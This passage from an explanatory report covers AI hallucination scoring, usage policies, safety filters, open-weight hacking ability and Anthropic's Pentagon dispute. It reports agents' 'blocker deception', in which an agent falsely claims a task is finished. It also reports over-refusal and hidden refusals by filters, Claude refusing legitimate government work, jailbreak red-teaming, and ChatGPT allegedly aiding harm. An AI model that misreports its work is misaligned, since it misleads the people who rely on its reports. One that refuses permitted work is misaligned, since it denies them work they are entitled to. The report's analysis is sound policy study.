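if it answers. This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, so the model should answer only when *p* > *t*.

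With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80% confident would gain an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same model would lose an average of one point by answering and should respond "I don't know" instead. A low threshold might suit a quiz app and a high one a hospital, but the tester has to state the threshold in advance so that the model can follow it.

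OpenAI illustrated the effect of grading when it announced the paper in September 2025. On one set of difficult factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores slightly higher if only right answers count. If a point is deducted for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

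The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time would answer when the threshold is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The scoring also treats "I don't know" as harmless. That is reasonable for a question about bridges but not for a person with chest pain, who needs the chatbot to tell them where to get help.

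Recent experiments suggest that developers can teach models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers significantly without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too large, a model learns to decline questions it could have answered. In September, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reported that ten small open models committed to an answer in 13% to 43% of cases where they should have abstained. Larger models did not always do better, as Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model did worse than its 3-billion-parameter model. Adjusting an internal mechanism lowered the rate in all ten, from 38% to 15% in one of Alibaba's Qwen models but only from 43% to 41% in one of Google's Gemma models.

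Reports on the leading commercial models are more general. Anthropic says hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, while 凤凰网 reported that developers saw more hallucination in GPT-6.2. Neither statement would help a hospital choose a threshold. To do that, a company would have to publish how often its model answers correctly, answers wrongly and abstains at several thresholds, on questions like those its customers ask.

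For agents, honesty about their own work may matter more than honesty about facts. An agent that can't run a program's tests but reports that the program is finished misleads its user, even if it gets no fact about the world wrong. OpenAI now tests for this. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and the GPT-6 Astra card covers what a model does when its search tool is broken. The same scoring can apply here, penalizing a false report of success more than an honest report of failure.

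### When an overstated claim breaks the law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, whether or not AI is involved. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. It had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they advertised as AI-powered.

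Two earlier cases were more directly about testing. DoNotPay sold a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because Workado had developed it for academic writing. That is little better than chance, so leaving out the type of text tested made the 98% claim almost worthless to most buyers.

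The FTC could check these specific claims against evidence. It has much less to disprove when a company only calls its AI "responsible". If regulators act only against false numbers, cautious lawyers may advise companies to publish none. Enforcement against exaggerated claims therefore works best alongside rules that require companies to disclose certain results.

In a more controversial proposal, the FTC also warned companies not to "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, because doing so might deceive consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection is strong because every developer steers its models' outputs to some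 extent. Consumers would gain more from knowing how a company steered its model than from a federal view of which answers are accurate.

Eight states are now testing whether a much less precise claim, that a product is safe, can be deceptive. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. A similar consumer protection strategy had already won $942 million from Meta.

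Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

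OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that it would work with experts to develop more. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has published relevant evidence. A week before the suits, it released a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on mental health and on the models' responses to users under 18. But a parent choosing an app for a teenager is unlikely to read a system card, and consumer law usually considers the impression an ordinary customer gets. If a company advertises its product as safe but reports the known failure rates only in a technical document, it has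 disclosed the system's limits to researchers but not to the people at risk.

### Attackers, rivals and unread documents

Disclosing a weakness can help attackers, so companies are right to withhold some details. If a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons works badly in one language, an attacker who learns which language it is will know where to start. The case for withholding the exact wording of a successful jailbreak is even clearer. A company can publish the overall failure rate immediately, give the details to trusted evaluators and release more after it has fixed the weakness. This reasoning does not apply to most limits, such as a hospital chatbot's poor advice in Romanian, because knowing about them does not help anyone mount an attack.

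Rivals may also learn from what a company publishes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers this an advantage where safety is concerned. She says social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Researchers at AI companies read rivals' system cards to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but the cards are often too vague to copy from. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property.

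Her argument is convincing for safeguards but weaker for methods that would also make a model more capable. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do, and it has less to lose from disclosure than a laboratory competing to build the most powerful model.

A system card can be useful even if only a few experts read it. The complaint that nobody reads these documents is partly true, and they are long. The cards that Campsie and colleagues collected averaged about 30,700 words, roughly two hours' reading. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which disclosed that the company was limiting Claude's usefulness for developing rival frontier models. Jonathon Ready spotted the passage, and on June 10 Willison (2026) drew attention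 to it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By June 11 Anthropic had changed the safeguard. According to the changelog in the *Claude Fable 5* card, such requests now go to an Opus model instead. The timing suggests that the criticism contributed to the change.

That kind of scrutiny is much less likely to help a hospital manager or a parent. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should decide who a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. Benchmark scores may help a researcher but mean little to an investor, who needs to know about risks to the business. The manager needs failure rates for the tasks her staff will use the system for, and the parent needs to know how the product responds when a teenager mentions suicide.

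A one-page summary for each audience, with a link to the full evidence, would be more useful than a long card or a vague warning. The company might include only the most flattering results, however. To guard against that, it could promise that every summary will include the worst result for any group of users, every important measure that has worsened since the last version, and the most serious known incident.

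## Refusing harmful requests from users

Honest disclosure helps people who want to use a model well but doesn't stop those who want to use it to hurt somebody, so companies also refuse certain requests. The first layer is a usage policy, which sets out what customers and users may do. Developers then train the model to decline forbidden requests and add filters to catch those it would still answer. They also monitor accounts, suspend some users and hear appeals. Some companies reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for users they have vetted, or remove dangerous material from the training data.

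### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both put new policies into force in November 2026, after about a month's notice. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban many of the same things outright, including weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, the promotion of suicide and the sexual exploitation of children. Both also restrict the use of a model's answers to train another model. OpenAI says this is for safety, because the new model could gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, but the rule also protects OpenAI's business.

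They differ more on these subjects:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | No general ban, but no deception or voter suppression | Banned, along with lobbying |
| Sexually explicit content | Banned | No general ban, but no sexual violence, non-consensual content or content involving minors |
| Police work | No decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, and no tracking of people | Only with OpenAI's approval |
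| Medical, legal, credit and similar decisions | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the individual affected | Human review of high-stakes actions, and a licensed professional's involvement in advice that needs a licence |
| Machinery that could injure people | Someone able to stop it, and safety limits that don't depend on the model | No separate rule |
| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments | Case by case, for partners OpenAI approves |

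Until September 2025, Anthropic broadly banned lobbying and campaign content. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), it dropped the ban because users found that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than the narrower rule that replaced it, since a filter can recognise a campaign speech but can't tell who secretly paid for it. However, the narrower rule is closer to the actual harm. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

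Anthropic's rule on human review is the more detailed of the two. In eleven areas, such as medicine, credit and housing, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim.

This rule would severely restrict the hypothetical health chatbot. It could explain what angina is without review. But if it used a user's symptoms to judge how urgently she needed care, a qualified person would have to check the answer first, even at three in the morning. It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who asks Claude directly about her own test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results among the everyday requests that its filters should now interrupt less often.

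Anthropic wants a person to "meaningfully review" recommendations and OpenAI wants "appropriate involvement" by a professional, but neither policy includes a test for whether this has happened. A clerk who spends nine seconds on each recommendation is not meaningfully reviewing it. A checkable rule might require customers to record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the model. Neither policy commits the company to publishing the exceptions it grants.

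### Refusals, filters and suspensions

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests with suitable responses, then rewarding similar responses to new requests. A well-trained model can decline part of a request and help with the rest, such as by explaining how a nerve agent affects the body but not how to make one. Results vary between developers. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

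A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system that checks requests, answers or both. Checking the answers matters because an innocent-looking request can produce a dangerous answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If a filter flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user. This kept the stronger model from helping with harmful requests that were flagged, while users whose harmless questions were flagged by mistake still got an answer.

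Anthropic paid outsiders to attack these filters. In over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many kinds of request, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about hacking, and the model complied with none of them, but the launch announcement doesn't give the number of requests. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak, but it wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

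That kind of detection requires monitoring whole accounts, because a filter that examines one conversation can miss a plan spread over many. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts of Russian origin that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A request for a short post about a think tank looks harmless by itself. But according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company's investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

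Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models at Fable 5's level for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it does not use the data for training and logs every time a person looks at it.

When Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or limit, suspend or close their account. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it invites users to appeal if they think it has made a mistake. The most dangerous requests are so rare that even an excellent filter will often be wrong when it flags a request.

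### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that users send a company 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. The company's filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.) It stops 95 harmful requests, but it also blocks 0.001 × 9,999,900, or about 10,000, harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

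As with the interpretability probe for sabotage, most flags are wrong because real cases are so rare.

A filter usually scores each request, and the company blocks those that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a higher threshold would catch 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.01% of the others. The company would block about 9,000 fewer harmless requests a day and let through 15 more harmful ones, a ratio of 600 to one. Blocking 600 harmless requests is probably worth it to stop one person from getting help with a biological weapon, but it isn't worth it to stop one insulting poem, so a company should set different thresholds for different harms.

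A second check can do better than a higher threshold. Suppose a slower and more expensive model examines the 10,095 flagged requests, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. Together the two checks block about 86 harmful requests and only 200 harmless ones, so about 30% of the final flags are correct. The company can afford the slower model because only one request in 1,000 reaches it.

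People can then review the remaining 285 or so cases. At ten minutes a case, this would take six reviewers a day, compared with about 210 for the original 10,095. But the second check has to use something the first did not, such as the rest of the conversation, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

Suspending someone requires stronger evidence than blocking a request. If a filter wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests at random, a person who sends ten a day has about a 97% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰). A company that suspended people after a single flag would eventually suspend nearly all its regular users. Under Anthropic's policy, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

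Waiting for several flags before suspending a user doesn't solve the problem of wrongful suspensions, because a filter's errors aren't random. A virologist or a security engineer may set off the same filter every day because of her job. Her appeal should go to a person who can consider who she is and what she does, because the filter would probably flag her again. Companies should also publish how many appeals succeed. The number would be an imperfect measure of wrongful suspensions, since some people leave without appealing, but outsiders could see whether appeals ever change anything.

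### How much filters block

Blocking a harmless request is a form of over-refusal. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters cautious at launch and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more than others. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, so a biologist could lose much of what she was paying for, while a novelist might not notice any difference.

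In August Anthropic changed its biology filter, which cut the number of requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred dual-use work, or research with both beneficial and dangerous uses, in fields such as virology and toxicology. In September, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. The founder of a firm that routes requests between models told Axios that such interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

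An 85% fall means the old filter blocked nearly seven times as many biology requests as the new one. If the new filter is just as safe, most of what the old one blocked was harmless. But a company could achieve the same fall by letting more dangerous requests through. Whenever a company announces fewer false alarms, it should also state what share of harmful test requests its filter still blocks.

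Tests of Anthropic's later models give some idea of how much filters reduce performance. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. On offensive hacking tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic tested it with filters that blocked answers outright, which is as it should be. Filters therefore affect most users very little, but they can greatly hinder people who do legitimate security work.

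Users can adapt to restrictions they can see, but the limit Anthropic briefly placed on Fable 5's help with developing rival models was invisible to those it affected. Willison noted Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 of the 10 million requests in the example. Those users couldn't have appealed, and they might have blamed themselves for the poor results. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to give developers a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

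### One model with two levels of access

Filters judge requests mainly by their content, but the same question about a software flaw may come from a thief or from the engineer trying to fix it. Tiered access lets a company also consider who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos, at the same price, through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

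A company can also tailor permissions to a user's work. In June, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version of the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters. A cancer researcher, for example, could then get help with proteins.

Vetting can reduce over-refusal without changing any thresholds. If half of the 10,000 wrong flags in the example were on requests from scientists and security engineers, and the company vetted all of these users, it would block 5,000 fewer harmless requests a day. It would still stop as many harmful requests from the general public.

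The main drawback is that vetting favours people with an institution behind them. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need these abilities as much as a bank's security team does, but will find it harder to prove who she is and why she needs them. Vetted accounts are also more valuable to thieves, so they need closer monitoring. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos by default. However, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement to store no data can keep that agreement until Anthropic finishes a system for monitoring data on customers' own infrastructure. Until then, some of the customers with the fewest filters may also be monitored the least.

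### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them without the company's filters. In October 2026 it tried to make its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to hackers by changing what the model learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security content in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

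It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and tested whether it could exploit them within three attempts. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

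The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which makes the removal look more effective, but a model that succeeds four times out of five is still very useful to an attacker, who can try another flaw when one fails.

Much of the ability probably survived because exploiting a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one, so a model that learns to program well also learns a good deal about hacking. Removal may work better for knowledge that has few everyday uses and appears in few documents, such as a specific step in making a weapon.

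Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek that was already available. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score if Moonshot had not removed the data, but the released version fell below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. Few developers publish results both with and without the removed data, and Maier suggests asking others to do so.

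### Paternalism, research and open weights

All these measures replace a user's judgement with a company's. This can be criticised as paternalistic, because adults can decide for themselves what to read and which risks to take. The objection is strong when only the user could be hurt. Anthropic's ban on erotic chats, for example, is hard to defend as protection for consenting adults, although a company may reasonably choose not to sell such a product. Weapons and hacking endanger people who have not agreed to any risk, so the objection is weak there.

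Children and people in crisis are harder cases because they may be less able to make the choices that the objection is meant to protect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to limit ChatGPT's answers about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teenagers, even in chats that seem harmless. That is a reasonable precaution for a 14-year-old, but it will also restrict adults whom OpenAI misclassifies, so they need an easy way to correct the mistake.

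In dual-use research, a refusal can harm people who never used the model. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the way the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy assembles. They did this better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus. Blocking it could delay a treatment, and counts of over-refusals would not include the patients who went without. But allowing it for everyone could contribute to an irreversible disaster. Vetted access is the best available compromise, if the company approves legitimate researchers quickly.

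Releasing a model's weights takes the decision to refuse requests away from the company. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't recall it, monitor its use or suspend anyone. It can enforce a usage policy only through the courts, and only if it learns of the violation. Some users want this independence because they have confidential data or reject the company's rules. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that seldom gets a security review. Attackers get the same help, so whether defenders benefit more depends largely on how quickly they can repair the flaws that both sides find.

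Moonshot defends its release partly by stating that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the limit rises whenever closed models improve. If every open developer followed it, freely available hacking ability could stay a few months behind the best closed models, however dangerous those became. An open model may also pose more risk than a closed model with the same scores, because the closed models come with filters and monitoring.

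*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay can give defenders time to find and fix flaws while the company still controls access, but the company loses that control once it publishes the weights. A firmer commitment would be to announce, before training a model, that the company will withhold the weights if the model scores above a stated limit on a hacking test.

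## Declining customers and contracts

A company can refuse a harmful request only if the request passes through a system it controls. When a government runs a model on its own secure network, the company that supplied it may never see any requests. The company then has to make most of its decisions before the sale, when it chooses whom to supply and on what terms.

### Four answers to a customer

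A company can decline to sell to a customer, but its product may still reach that customer inside another company's product. For example, US defence contractors sell products containing Anthropic's model Claude to the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A refusal therefore has to cover resale too.

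The company can instead sell with limits in the contract. The limits can be precise, and a breach gives the company grounds to end the deal, but the company has to discover it first.

A company can also build limits into the product, by training a model to decline certain tasks or by leaving out a feature. These limits work without anyone monitoring use, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

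Finally, the company can sell for any lawful use. Most firms sell most things this way, and nobody expects a spreadsheet maker to vet its buyers. This works less well when the law doesn't yet cover what the product can do, or when the customer is a government that decides for itself, sometimes in secret, what the law allows.

### Deciding whether to sell

Suppose a company makes software that matches faces in video to photographs, and a reseller wants to buy it for "a public safety agency". (The company and its figures are invented.)

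The company should first identify the end user. A reseller's name is not enough, and neither is a ministry's, because the same ministry may include both a passport office and a secret police unit. If the reseller won't say who will use the software, the company should not sell.

It should then describe the worst credible use, meaning one that the customer has a motive for and the product would make practical. Here, the agency might film a protest and identify everyone who attended. The customer's past conduct is better evidence of how it will use the product than its assurances are.

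Next, the company should ask what it could observe after the sale. It may see nothing if the software runs in the agency's own data centre. If the software runs in the company's cloud, the company may see how much the agency uses it but not whose faces the agency searches for. When a contract bans a use that the company cannot detect, the company has to rely on the customer's honesty or on a journalist to report the breach.

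The last step is to estimate what would happen if a rival supplied the agency instead. Suppose the software would lead to 100 wrongful arrests a year over a three-year contract, or 300 in all. If the company refuses, there is an 80% chance that a rival will step in after six months with less accurate software, which would cause 120 wrongful arrests a year. The expected total is then

0.8 × 2.5 × 120 = 240

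Refusing would prevent 60 wrongful arrests on average. But if a rival were certain to step in immediately, the total would be 360, and refusing would make things worse by this measure. The company has a financial reason to believe a rival is waiting, so it should look for evidence of one, such as a competing bid. The calculation also leaves out harms that are hard to count, such as people staying away from protests.

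Selling the agency a restricted version, which compares one traveller with one passport photograph and can't search a crowd, may be better than simply accepting or declining the contract. The company should decline if the worst credible use would cause severe harm and it can neither detect that use nor design the product to prevent it.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how hard these decisions become when the customer is powerful. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military work than for commercial work and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and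 lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human making the decision.

Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude. The military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

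On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The relevant section of his memo was titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

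On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation was dated March 3. On the morning of March 4, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

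### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, each with its own route to court. Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one concerning section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code and the other section 3252 of Title 10, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. On April 8, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

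On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress meant covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't access or change a model after installation and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before using it.

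Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That fairly describes the limits of interpretability, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

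Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and the Pentagon complained in its four-page justification about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures came the day after Amodei's statement, while private negotiations were still polite. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it.

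The ruling protects companies less than it may seem to. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier.

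### The appeals court's opposite result

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in keeping Claude in its systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model that shuts down and causes a military operation to fail.

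| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Section 4713, from 2018, which also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Measures reviewed | One designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other designation |
| Reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
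| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Judgement of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Balancing the risks is a matter for the president and the secretary |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. An openly stated contract term is hard to describe as sabotage, but a court that reads "manipulate" broadly could apply it to a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson also read the law narrowly in her dissent, arguing that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

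The two cases also differ in scope. A ban on all business with military contractors is much easier to see as punishment than a decision to keep one product out of military systems. But this difference does not fully reconcile the findings on motive, because the same official made both designations at the same time, after the same quarrel.

The courts also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the refusals at the disease control agency as a solved problem with a commercial product, while the majority counted Claude's refusals of government tasks as evidence of risk. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon Anthropic did not object to that use, but the majority cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed it.

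The majority's worry about unexpected refusals is legitimate, since a commander needs to know what a tool will do. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by testing Claude for refusals or buying a different model. A Lawfare article argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", and that seems right.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the decision exposed US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation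 remains in place.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce those limits by running the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

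In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". His criticism is strongest on weapons, because the published wording barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. But OpenAI's arrangement might let it notice a violation, whereas Anthropic had firmer wording but could not see whether the military was following it.

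The government has since tried to limit suppliers' technical control as well. A presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model the military depends on unless they have prior approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A supplier that wants built-in limits therefore needs to agree on them before delivery.

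### Google's weapons pledge

Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance was broader than Anthropic's two limits, and the company kept it for less than seven years. Besides weapons, the pledge covered other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. After protests by thousands of employees, Google let its Project Maven contract lapse in 2019. It also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

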